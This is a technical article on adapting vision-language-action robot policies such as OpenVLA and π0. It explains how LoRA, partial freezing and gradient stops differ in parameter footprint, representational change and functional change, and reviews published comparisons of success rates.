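# Few trained parameters and small functional change in adapter-tuned and partly frozen robot policies

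## How robot policies are adapted, and three meanings of "small change"

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to actions. It is built on a vision-language model already trained on internet images and text. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) count a system as a VLA only if it generates control commands directly, which excludes systems where a language model only chooses among pre-trained skills. They trace the now standard recipe to RT-2, a policy whose developers tuned a vision-language model on web data and robot demonstrations together.

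Most users tune an existing policy on demonstrations from their own robot, sometimes only a few dozen, rather than train one from scratch. They have to decide which of the policy's several billion parameters to train, and many train only a small fraction. The resulting change to the policy can be called "small" in several senses, and a change that is small in one sense may not be small in the others.

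### Two routes from the backbone to an action

The pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA is its backbone. A vision encoder turns patches of the camera image into vectors, and a language model processes those vectors and the words of the instruction as one sequence, in which each slot is called a token. Designs differ mainly in the component that turns the backbone's internal state into movement, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes as the most actively explored part of VLA design.

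In OpenVLA, an open policy with 7 billion parameters, the backbone outputs the actions itself. Each action is seven numbers describing how the robot's hand should move. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides each number's range in the training data, excluding the most extreme 1% at either end, into 256 bins and assigns each bin to one of the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary. The model then chooses a movement the same way it predicts the next word. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a variant, OpenVLA-OFT, that replaces the final vocabulary layer with a four-layer network producing continuous numbers. Most of the processing that turns perception into action still happens inside the language model in this variant.

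*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate network instead. Its backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and the added network is an action expert of about 300 million parameters, initialized randomly. Image and instruction tokens pass through the backbone's weights, while the robot's joint angles and planned actions pass through the expert's. The two streams interact only in the attention layers, where tokens draw information from one another. The expert uses flow matching to refine random noise into a chunk of 50 future actions in ten steps. A mask stops image and instruction tokens from attending to the joint angles and actions, so when the robot is running, information flows only from the backbone to the expert. GR00T N1.7, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines alongside π0's successor π0.5, makes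 the same kind of connection through cross-attention, with its action module attending to the backbone's encoding of the scene and instruction.

During training, gradients, which determine how each weight is adjusted, flow from the expert back into the backbone unless someone blocks them. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues that gradients from a new, randomly initialised expert can disturb the backbone, and proposes blocking them at the boundary. The backbone still learns, because the same recipe trains it to predict actions as tokens. An "insulated" backbone is therefore not frozen, and anyone judging a released policy should check which of the two its developers mean.

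### Full fine-tuning, partial freezing and LoRA

Full fine-tuning trains every parameter on the new data. Partial freezing trains some layers or modules and leaves the others at their old values. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models, keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains a small correction that runs beside it. If $x$ is the vector that enters a layer and $h$ the vector that leaves it, then

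$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $W_0$ is the fixed pretrained matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns and compresses $x$ to $r$ numbers, which $B$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, expands to $d$ numbers. The rank $r$ is a setting, usually far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction, and Hu and colleagues remark that with Adam, a common training algorithm, tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

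For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 trains only 262,144. After training, the correction can be added to $W_0$ and the sum stored, which gives a network of the same shape and speed as a fully tuned one.

*OpenVLA* compares several of these choices on a slightly smaller version of the model:

| Choice | What training alters | Parameters trained (millions) | Share of the model |
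|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 7,188.1 | 100% |
| Frozen vision | Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760.4 | 94% |
| Sandwich | Vision encoder, token embeddings, last layer | 914.2 | 13% |
| Last layer only | Last layer, token embeddings | 465.1 | 6.5% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | A correction to every linear layer | 195.2 | 2.7% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | A correction to every linear layer | 97.6 | 1.4% |

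LoRA trains the fewest parameters of any method in this table, but it changes nearly the widest range of layers. At rank 32 it trains about a fifth as many parameters as last-layer tuning and alters every linear layer in the network, including those in the vision encoder. Such a run trains 1.4% of the parameters, but that percentage would be the same if all the trained parameters were in a single layer.

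Rank caps the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far the matrix moves along them, because nothing bounds the entries of $A$ and $B$. Hu and colleagues measured this in one attention matrix of GPT-3. Their rank-4 update had a norm (the square root of the summed squares of its entries) of 6.91, against 61.95 for the whole pretrained matrix. But the pretrained matrix had a norm of only 0.32 along the update's four directions, so the update amplified these little-used directions by a factor of about 21.5. The rank-64 update to the same matrix had sixteen times as many parameters but a smaller norm, 3.57.

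### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

When a policy processes an image and an instruction, every layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The model's representation of a scene is the pattern of activations that the scene produces. A feature is a property encoded in that pattern, such as the gripper being closed or a cup standing to the left of the plate. Researchers often look for a feature as a direction in activation space, where the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

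A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one, a researcher records the activations at some layer over many scenes, labels each scene (for example, gripper open or gripper closed), fits the classifier and tests it on new scenes. High accuracy means that the information can be decoded from that layer, but not necessarily that the policy uses it when it acts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels in advance. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each activation vector $a$ as

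$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and almost all of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given input. People then look at the scenes that give a particular $f_i$ a high value and attach a label to it, such as "approaching a handle". The label is a human reading of examples, and it can be wrong even for the model on which the SAE was trained.

Probes and SAEs are trained on one model's activations at one layer. A probe for "gripper closed" will still return an answer for every image when applied to a tuned model, even if its direction is no longer related to the gripper.

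### Footprint, representation, function

*Parameter footprint* is how many parameters were trained and where they sit in the network. Anyone can find it in the training configuration without running the model. *Representational change* is the difference between the activations of the original and tuned models on the same inputs, so measuring it requires running both. *Functional change* is the difference in their outputs on the same inputs and, for a robot, in its behavior. A robot acts in a closed loop, where each movement affects the next camera image, so a small difference in output can grow over the course of a task.

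Two artificial cases show that these meanings don't logically imply one another. In the first, someone trains only a multiplier on a policy's final continuous output, and it ends up at −1. The footprint is one parameter and no activation before the multiplier has changed, but the robot now moves the wrong way. In the second, someone shuffles the units inside a hidden layer and rearranges the next layer's weights to match. A unit-by-unit comparison shows large changes in that layer's activations, but every output is the same as before. Real training rarely produces such clean cases, but whether a small footprint goes with small changes elsewhere is still an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one policy to the next.

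How far the weights move is another quantity, and it is easily confused with the footprint. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) changes the movement style of an OpenVLA-OFT policy by training between a handful and a few hundred parameters. It records the overall size of the weight change separately from the parameter count, so one can hold the size fixed and study the effect of the change's direction.

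The inference at issue is that if training changed few parameters (a small footprint), the policy's representations and behaviour must have stayed close to the original. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, state a version of it when they describe LoRA as "limiting representation drift". Their main evidence is that policies built on LoRA-adapted backbones succeed more often than policies built on fully tuned ones. They also find that full fine-tuning reduces the backbone's general vision-language ability more than LoRA does. Both results concern what a model can do, so limited drift in the activations is a reasonable explanation for them, but they don't show it directly. Similarly, *Lift, See, Act* (2026) chooses LoRA for its vision encoder on the grounds that it preserves the pretrained model's general visual ability, and supports the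 choice by comparing success rates.

Other papers are more guarded. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026), a study of a model that matches images with text, presents the inference as an intuition that a model may be expected to stay closer to its pretrained geometry when the space of updates is constrained. It then compares LoRA and full fine-tuning at identical learning rates, because the learning rate alone can cause substantial drift, which seriously confounds any comparison that lets the two methods use different rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states that "low rank does not guarantee preservation of earlier skills".

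If researchers have mapped a layer with probes or an SAE, the map may not hold after later tuning, even if the layer stays frozen. Assuming that it does is a second inference that rests on the first. The layer's weights are the same, but tuning may have altered the inputs it receives from the layers below, and its activations may pass to an entirely new readout (whatever turns them into actions).

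### Where the belief came from

In 2018 Li and colleagues proposed a way to measure how many free numbers a learning problem really requires, which they called its intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to a puzzle about language models: why can ordinary training tune hundreds of millions of parameters successfully on a few thousand examples, or even a few hundred? They wrote the tuned parameters as

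$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z)$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained values, $z$ is a short list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over the full set of parameters. They then looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gave 85% accuracy, the target was 76.5%.

For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, only 207 numbers were enough for a task of recognising paraphrases and 774 for recognising duplicate questions. The number required fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower for larger models.

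Inspired by this, Hu and colleagues hypothesised the following year that the change in the weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank", and built LoRA on that idea. Their claim is related to the earlier one but different, because a random projection of 207 numbers changes practically every parameter at once, and the change to any single matrix will in general have full rank. Their evidence came from GPT-3, where rank-1 corrections to two types of attention matrix scored 73.4% on a task of turning questions into database queries, and rank-64 corrections scored 73.5%. In a footnote, they say they do not expect a small rank to work for every task, and give the example of a task in a language other than that of pretraining. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes an adapter, TinyLoRA, that scales down to a single trained parameter.

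There is some evidence that a low-rank update to a robot policy can work well enough without resembling the update that unconstrained training would produce. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of industrial manipulation, finds no statistically significant loss of performance from LoRA. Yet capturing 95% of the squared size of the weight updates from unconstrained training takes a rank of about 441 in the action expert's feedforward layers and about 1,402 in the vision-language model's. In the vision-language model's feedforward layers, rank 32 captures only roughly 37%.

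All of this work studies how few parameters are enough to learn a task, not how little else changes. The 90% criterion covers only the score on the trained task, so a model that learned to recognise paraphrases but lost every other ability would still pass. The definition also doesn't limit how far $P(z)$ can move the parameters. If anything, the result is a reason for more caution about training few parameters, because a couple of hundred well-chosen numbers can turn a general language model into a working paraphrase detector.

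Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights that the two methods produce in language models when both perform a task equally well. They knew of no earlier work that had done this. They found structural differences, including new dominant directions in the LoRA-tuned matrices, which they call intruder dimensions. LoRA-tuned models usually lost less of their earlier abilities than fully fine-tuned ones, but with other choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate they lost more, at nearly identical accuracy on the new task.

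## Working out what a freezing pattern guarantees

Anyone who knows which parameters a run trained can work out part of what changed without running the policy. If nothing that feeds an activation has changed, the activation is exactly the same as before, so it need not be measured. In many common setups, including most called LoRA, this guarantee covers much less of the network than the word "frozen" suggests.

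### The upstream rule

An activation is the end of a chain of calculations that starts with the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. A parameter is upstream of the activation if it takes part anywhere in that chain. One can therefore write

$$a = f(x;\, \theta_{\text{up}})$$

where $x$ is everything the model receives as input and $\theta_{\text{up}}$ is the set of upstream parameters. If training left all of $\theta_{\text{up}}$ alone, $f$ is the same function as before for every possible $x$, including scenes nobody has tried. If training changed even one upstream parameter, the guarantee is gone. The activation may still come out the same, or nearly the same, but only a measurement can show that.

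Freezing part of a policy guarantees only that this part will give the same output for the same input. A tuned robot moves differently, so its camera records different images, and a frozen vision encoder will then produce activations that the original policy never produced.

A frozen layer has no such guarantee if training changed anything that feeds it.

| What training changes | Activations guaranteed to be the same function of the input |
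|---|---|
| Only the action expert, in a π0-type policy | Every activation in the backbone |
| Only layers 25–32 of a 32-layer language model | The vision encoder and layers 1–24 |
| LoRA adapters in layers 25–32 only | The vision encoder and layers 1–24 |
| LoRA adapters on every linear layer, vision included | Only the initial patch and word vectors |
| The vision encoder, under a frozen language model | The language model's activations on text without images |

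Training late layers in full gives the same guarantee as putting small adapters in them, because the rule depends on where the trained parameters are, not how many there are. The rule also applies within a layer. If the only adapter in layer 25 is on the value matrix, that layer's attention pattern is still guaranteed to stay the same, since it depends on other matrices.

The policy in the last row has billions of unchanged parameters, but its freezing pattern guarantees nothing for inputs that include a camera image. Every image token reaches the language model altered, which also changes the instruction tokens that attend to it.

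A setting's published label may not make clear which row applies. The "last layer only" setting in *OpenVLA* also trains the token embedding matrix, which turns each word into a vector before the first layer. Because that matrix comes before every layer of the language model, only the vision encoder keeps its guarantee. Training the "output layer" has the same effect in language models that use one matrix both to embed input words and to score output words.

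A run described as LoRA may also train some of the original weights in full. In *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the standard rank-32 run on π0 trains 496 million parameters because it tunes the entire vision encoder alongside the adapters. Almost nothing in the backbone is then guaranteed to stay the same. Freezing the vision encoder reduces the count to 81 million and guarantees that the same input produces the same activations as before fine-tuning, up to the first layer of the language model.

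New modules count as trained parameters even when every original weight stays put. OpenVLA-OFT+, a variant of OpenVLA-OFT for a two-armed robot, adds small networks inside the vision encoder that rescale and shift its features according to the instruction:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from the average of the instruction's word vectors. They start near zero, and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* explains that this helps preserve the encoder's original activations at the start of tuning. Training can move them away from zero, so the same photograph can then produce different visual features under different instructions.

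### One-way attention in π0-type policies

The first row of the table depends on how the backbone and the expert exchange information. In an attention layer every token produces a query, a key and a value. A token's result is a weighted average of the values of the tokens it may read, and the weights depend on how well its query matches their keys. With backbone tokens labelled $b$ and expert tokens labelled $a$, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* writes the table of weights as

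$$P = \begin{pmatrix} P_{bb} & 0 \\ P_{ab} & P_{aa} \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row corresponds to a token that attends, and each column to a token it attends to. $P_{ab}$ lets the action tokens attend to the backbone's keys and values. The zero at the top right means that image and instruction tokens give no attention weight to the expert's tokens, so their first-layer outputs depend only on backbone tokens and backbone weights. Those outputs are the input to the second layer, so the same holds there and in every later layer. No expert parameter therefore affects any backbone activation, and training the expert doesn't change the activations of a fully frozen backbone.

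Black and colleagues introduced this mask in π0 to keep the backbone's inputs close to those of its pretraining. With this mask, the observation's keys and values don't depend on the noisy actions, so π0 computes them once and reuses them for all ten refinement steps. If a policy's code caches them this way and the policy still works as trained, the backbone's output can't depend on the noisy actions, since the cached values would otherwise be wrong after the first step.

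Other policies share the design. *π0.5* (2025) describes information as flowing in one direction, from the vision-language model to the expert, and *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) uses the same three blocks as π0, with images and instruction first, then robot state, then actions. But in HybridVLA, a baseline in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, the tokens that the language model generates can attend to the noisy action inputs, so the parameters that encode those inputs can affect part of the backbone's activity.

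In π0, the robot's state enters through the expert, so the backbone never receives it. The standard π0.5 instead writes joint readings as numbers in the text prompt, which the backbone processes. *EndoVLA-OOV* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted π0.5 to steer an endoscope and moved the state back out of the prompt into a new encoder that feeds the expert. The backbone therefore no longer receives these numbers, which would change its activations even if its weights were left unchanged.

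### Policies that feed their own outputs back

OpenVLA produces the seven numbers of an action one token at a time, feeding each chosen token back in as input for the next. Suppose someone trains only the final layer, which scores the vocabulary. The layers below it still compute the same functions. Their activations at the image and instruction positions also don't change for a given image and instruction, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. But if the new scores change the first action token, every frozen layer receives different input from that point on.

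A comparison of two such models should therefore give both the same action tokens, for example those of a human demonstration, as training does. Otherwise it will mix changes in the network with changes in the earlier action tokens that each model generated and now takes as input.

OpenVLA-OFT removes this feedback by giving the model empty placeholders for all the actions and predicting them in one pass. It also lets every token attend to every other, which changes the activations of image tokens even if no weight changes, because those tokens could previously attend only to what came before them. When the policy uses the robot's state, a newly trained network with 17 million parameters turns the joint readings into a token that the image tokens can now attend to. Even with the entire language model frozen, nearly all of its activations would then depend on trained parameters.

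In a related case from *VLA-Adapter* (2025), a frozen backbone receives trainable query vectors as extra inputs. Activations at the query positions therefore depend on trained parameters, even though the backbone has none. Activations at the image tokens are still guaranteed to stay unchanged if the attention mask prevents those tokens from attending to the queries. OpenVLA-OFT's placeholders, by contrast, start as zeros, and according to *VLA-Adapter*, training doesn't change them when the backbone is frozen.

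### Freezing and stopping gradients

Freezing keeps chosen weights fixed during training, whatever the loss, while a gradient stop blocks gradients at one point in the calculation. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* puts a gradient stop where the expert attends to the backbone. The expert computes its attention weights from $\mathrm{sg}(K_b)$ instead of the backbone's keys $K_b$, and averages $\mathrm{sg}(V_b)$ instead of the values $V_b$. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input unchanged, so adding it changes no activation. During training, however, it treats that input as a constant, so the expert's loss does not update the backbone.

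When the gradient from one loss is stopped before the backbone, other losses can still change the backbone. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for two-armed tasks with up to three losses: one for continuous actions, one for the same actions written as tokens, and one for predicting the next subtask in words. In their insulated runs, the continuous-action loss has zero gradient with respect to the backbone, but the token losses kept changing the backbone for 300,000 steps, so the upstream rule guarantees nothing about its activations. This is by design. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* reports better instruction following with the gradient stopped, and calls stopping it sensible if and only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly.

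Freezing without a gradient stop is just as common. Training a vision encoder that feeds a frozen language model requires gradients to pass back through the frozen layers, but the weights in those layers don't change. If a gradient stop blocks the only loss that reaches some weights, those weights are nearly frozen but may still change, because many training algorithms include weight decay, which can shrink a weight slightly at every step even when its gradient is zero.

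Choghari and colleagues started from the π0.5 implementation in LeRobot, an open robotics library. That version did not support insulation, so they had to add it themselves.

### Changes that a freezing pattern leaves out

Sometimes the configuration trains more than its user intended. The usual software for LoRA chooses layers by matching their names, so a list meant for the language model also puts adapters in the vision encoder if both use the same names for their attention matrices, as in a model discussed in the Hugging Face forum thread *Creating language model only Lora Config*. The filter that comes with OpenPI, the public code for π0 and π0.5, covers only the transformer paths, and Ng and colleagues froze the vision encoder and the input and output layers separately. In OpenTau, another toolkit for training π0, the option to train only the expert defaults to false in the policy's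 main configuration but to true in a lower-level class.

Even a correct list of trained parameters leaves out several things that affect activations.

Quantisation stores weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which shifts activations throughout the network. This shift may not show up in success rates. In *OpenVLA*'s tests, the 4-bit version succeeded in 71.9% of trials and the 16-bit version in 71.3%. The 8-bit version succeeded in only 58.1%, but *OpenVLA* attributes the drop to slow processing, since both quantised versions predicted action tokens about equally well on recorded data. Loading a 32-bit checkpoint in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, causes a milder form of the same problem.

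Merging adapters causes problems for the same reason. Adding a LoRA correction of 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 and storing the sum in bfloat16 gives 1.0 again, while other corrections are rounded up. The merged model therefore differs slightly from the one that ran during training. Its file also no longer lists which matrices had adapters, and subtracting the original weights recovers each correction only approximately.

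Normalisation poses two different risks. First, some convolutional networks keep running averages of their activations and update them during training even when every learned parameter is frozen. The transformers in OpenVLA and π0 don't keep such averages, but a policy with a convolutional camera encoder may. Second, developers rescale joint readings and actions with statistics from their own data. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* computed a new mean and standard deviation over 800 demonstrations for its UR5e experiments. In π0, new statistics change the action expert's inputs. In π0.5, they change the numbers in the prompt, and so the backbone's activations.

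If training changes only the new tokens' rows in the embedding matrix, the policy's response to prompts without those tokens stays the same. Training the whole matrix can change its response to those prompts too.

Image preprocessing changes the input before the network's weights act on it. For a soft robot, *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) cropped and scaled the main camera's view and flipped the wrist camera's view. Ng and colleagues filled the policy's three image slots with a frame from the start of the episode, a recent frame and the current one. In both cases, even if the network remains the same function of the processed images, it is a different function of what the camera recorded.

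### A bitwise check on fixed inputs

Because the guarantee is exact, the test requires identical activations from the original and tuned checkpoints. A similarity score of 0.999 fails, since a small trained change could explain the difference. The test needs both checkpoints and a few dozen recorded observations.

1. Compare every supposedly frozen tensor in the two checkpoints, including stored running averages. All the numbers should be equal at the same precision.
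2. Pass the raw observations through each policy's own preprocessing and compare the resulting pixels, token numbers and state values. Differences here come from the image pipeline, the prompt or the normalisation statistics.
3. Save one set of processed inputs and give it to both models. Turn off dropout and the updating of averages, and use the same machine, software, precision and batch size. Fix the random noise for a flow-matching policy, and the action tokens for a policy that feeds them back.
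4. Run the original model twice. If the two runs disagree, the software is adding numbers in a varying order, and the setup needs fixing before any comparison means much.
5. Record the activations of both models at every layer and token position, and find the first place where they differ.

The first difference in activations should appear at the first trained parameter. If one appears earlier, the list of changes is missing something in the setup. If none appears anywhere, the adapter has usually failed to load. An untrained LoRA adapter is useful for a trial run because $B$ starts at zero, so attaching the adapter should leave every activation identical.

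Equality on a few dozen inputs shows that the checkpoint and the code match the wiring diagram. Equality on every other input then follows from the upstream rule, not from the test alone.

### Why the parameter count doesn't settle it

A rank-32 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains 262,144 numbers, 1.56% as many as the 16,777,216 in the matrix. It adds $BAx$ to the layer's output for an input $x$. Assuming that training has given both $A$ and $B$ their full rank of 32, this addition is zero only when $Ax = 0$, which requires $x$ to lie exactly within a subspace of $4{,}096 - 32 = 4{,}064$ dimensions. Hardly any vector does, because even a small component in the remaining 32 directions makes the addition nonzero. Rounding aside, the correction therefore changes the layer's output for nearly every input.

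The change could be negligible or large, and the number of trained parameters doesn't determine which. A vector pointing in a random direction has on average only 0.8% of its squared length in those 32 directions. But training doesn't choose the directions at random, and nothing limits how strongly $B$ amplifies them.

The π0 runs in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* show that the number of trained parameters can be a badly misleading guide to what a freezing pattern guarantees. Training only the action expert changes 315 million parameters but guarantees that every activation in the backbone stays the same, although the expert may use those activations differently. Rank-32 LoRA with a frozen vision encoder changes 81 million parameters, about a quarter as many, yet any activation from the first layer of the language model onwards may change.

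### An inventory to fill in

The form below follows the data from the camera to the motors. It uses as its example the π0.5 baseline that Ng and colleagues tuned for their endoscope and documented tensor by tensor. The first trained or altered entry from the top ends the guarantee for every part that takes input from it.

| Item | What to record | Example: π0.5 baseline of Ng and colleagues | Policy under review |
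|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Starting model, precision, merged or separate adapters | Official π0.5 base model; original weights in bfloat16 | |
| Images | Cameras, order, cropping, scaling, flipping | Three views from different moments of the episode | |
| Vision encoder and image projection | Frozen, adapted or trained; added modules | Frozen | |
| Prompt and token embeddings | New tokens, trained rows, changed wording | Embeddings frozen; robot state written as text | |
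| Normalisation | Source of the statistics; any running averages | Statistics from the endoscope data | |
| Language model | Each trained or adapted layer and matrix, with rank | Rank-16 LoRA on attention and feedforward matrices in every layer | |
| Attention mask | Whether image and instruction tokens can read state, query or action tokens | State is in the prompt, so they can read it; they can't read the expert's actions | |
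| Action expert or output head | New, frozen, adapted or trained | Rank-32 LoRA in every layer; input and output projections frozen | |
| Losses | Each loss, and the weights its gradient reaches | Flow-matching loss, which trains both sets of adapters | |
| Last guaranteed activation | The final point with nothing trained upstream | Image projection output and word vectors, given the same processed inputs | |
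| Bitwise check | First layer and token position that differ | Expected in the language model's first layer | |

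## Choosing which parts to train

Developers compare freezing patterns by success rate and memory use, because they want a robot that does its task and a training run that fits on their hardware. They rarely choose a pattern for its guarantees. Published comparisons conflict, partly because runs with the same label, usually "LoRA", train different sets of weights.

### OpenVLA's comparison in 2024

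*OpenVLA* (2024) reports results for six ways of tuning its model, each tested 33 times on tabletop tasks with a Franka arm, a common research robot. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 69.7% of attempts, and LoRA succeeded in 68.2% at both rank 32 and rank 64. The "sandwich" setting, which trains the vision encoder, the token embeddings and the last layer, reached 62.1%. Freezing only the vision encoder gave 47.0%, and training only the last layer and the token embeddings gave 30.3%.

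The number of trained parameters predicts these scores poorly. The version with frozen vision trained 94% of the model and lost 23 percentage points, while rank-32 LoRA trained 1.4% and lost almost nothing. LoRA and the sandwich setting both adapt the vision encoder, and the two weakest versions don't, which suggests that the model most needed to adjust to the robot's camera images.

Each score comes from 33 attempts and has a standard error of about seven points. The comparison is good evidence that freezing vision lowered the score, but it could easily have missed a ten-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. It also covered only two LoRA ranks, on a model without an action expert.

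### π0 on a UR5e arm

*On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* ran a larger comparison on π0. The robot was a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, fitted with a gripper and cameras that supplied three image streams. Operators recorded 200 demonstrations of each of four tasks, about 5.5 hours in total:

- inserting a bolt into a round hole
- inserting a bolt into a hexagonal recess, which also requires the right orientation
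- picking the correct bolt from a tray of distractors and placing it in a bin
- pressing a bearing into its housing against friction

Each tuned policy made 20 attempts at each task. The score is task progress (the share of a task's steps that the robot completed), averaged over all 80 attempts, so a robot that grasps the bolt but never inserts it gets partial credit. Without tuning, π0 scored 0.00.

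| Vision encoder | Language model | Action expert | Parameters trained (millions) | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Full | 3,238 | 0.76 |
| Full | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 | 496 | 0.74 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 | 91 | 0.43 |
| Frozen | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 | 81 | 0.14 |
| Frozen | Frozen | Full | 315 | 0.15 |

The study's main finding, that LoRA shows no statistically significant loss, is based on the run with 0.74 progress. That run also trained the whole vision encoder, which holds about 415 million of the run's 496 million trained parameters (84%). When the vision encoder was trained with LoRA too, as most readers would expect from the label "LoRA", progress fell to 0.43.

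The vision encoder's 415 million parameters were fully trainable at every rank in the study's sweep, while the adapters grew from about 23 million parameters at rank 8 to 626 million at rank 256. Apart from rank 32, the scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.72. Two further runs gave the language model and the expert unequal ranks (16 and 128, or the reverse), and both scored 0.69. In this sweep, the rank in the language model and the expert therefore mattered little once the vision encoder could change freely.

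"No significant loss" is also weaker than "no loss". The 95% intervals are about ±0.07 for full fine-tuning and ±0.08 for rank 32. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.02 has an interval of roughly ±0.11, so LoRA could have lowered task progress by more than 0.1 without the difference being significant. The gaps to the three lowest scores in the table are far larger, and each is significant in the study at p < 0.001.

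The two runs at the bottom of the table both froze the vision encoder, and the one with adapters in the language model did no better than the one without. The study concludes from these runs that adaptation needs both "semantic and visual plasticity", but they support only the need for visual plasticity. Testing whether the language model must change would require a run that trains the vision encoder while freezing the language model, and the study has no such run.

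OpenVLA's LoRA runs also put adapters in the vision encoder and matched full fine-tuning, but on the UR5e the same choice scored 0.31 lower than training that encoder fully. The training settings may account for some of this difference. Every UR5e run used the same peak learning rate, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and LoRA often works best at a higher rate than full training does, so the vision adapters may have learned too slowly. Learning may also have been slow at the large ranks, according to the UR5e study, because standard LoRA divides the correction by the rank. That may explain some of the plateau beyond rank 32.

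The practical advantage of the 0.74 run is that it uses less memory. Weights and optimizer state take 36.2 GiB in full fine-tuning and 10.8 GiB in this run, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. Freezing the vision encoder would reduce memory use only a little further, to 6.9 GiB, and the resulting policy hardly works.

### How many directions a full update uses

The study also examined the weights that full fine-tuning had changed. For a matrix whose weights moved by $\Delta W$, it computed the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the matrix moved along each of a set of perpendicular directions. It then found the smallest $k$ for which

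$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $\Delta W$. The "energy" of an update is this squared size. In the feedforward layers, this gave the averages mentioned earlier, 1,402 for the language model and 441 for the action expert, and 597 for the vision encoder. These matrices differ in size, so the study also expressed $k$ as a share of the largest possible rank. The vision encoder then had the most spread-out update, at about 52%, followed by the language model at 47% and the expert at 31%.

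The language model's last feedforward layer stands out because one set of its weights needed about 3,500 of 4,096 possible directions. The study attributes this to the backbone's original training, which used that layer to predict the next word, a task of little use for moving an arm.

The best rank-32 approximation of the language model's update captures only about 37% of the update's energy, leaving an error of $\sqrt{1-0.37} \approx 0.79$ times the update's size. Yet the rank-32 policy did about as well as the fully tuned one. The study suggests that the task requires only a small part of the full update and that the rest may be noise.

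That is plausible, but the spectrum alone can't establish it. LoRA is trained to lower the task loss, not to reproduce the full update, so it may have found a different solution. Also, nothing in full fine-tuning limits the update to the directions the task needs. The figure of 1,402 describes the result of unconstrained training, not the minimum rank for the task, and a developer who used it to set the LoRA rank would waste memory.

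### Why another study finds that π0 needs rank 128

In *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that a rank of 32 was far too small for π0. They used an AgileX PiPER arm, which was not in π0's pretraining data, and recorded 120 demonstrations of each of four tasks: opening a pot, pouring a block into a basket, pressing a button, and moving a toy grape into a basket. The table shows success rates averaged over the four tasks. The rates for individual tasks differ by multiples of 6.7 points, which implies 15 attempts per task.

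| Training | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 6.7% | 23.3% | 41.7% | 78.3% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| One policy for all four tasks | 11.7% | 21.7% | 41.7% | 48.3% | 60.0% | 83.3% |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning between rank 64 and rank 128 when each task had its own policy, but never did when one policy covered all four tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to interference, since the tasks share the same few directions. That explanation fits the pouring task, where the shared policy's success rate fell from 53.3% at rank 32 to 26.7% at rank 128.

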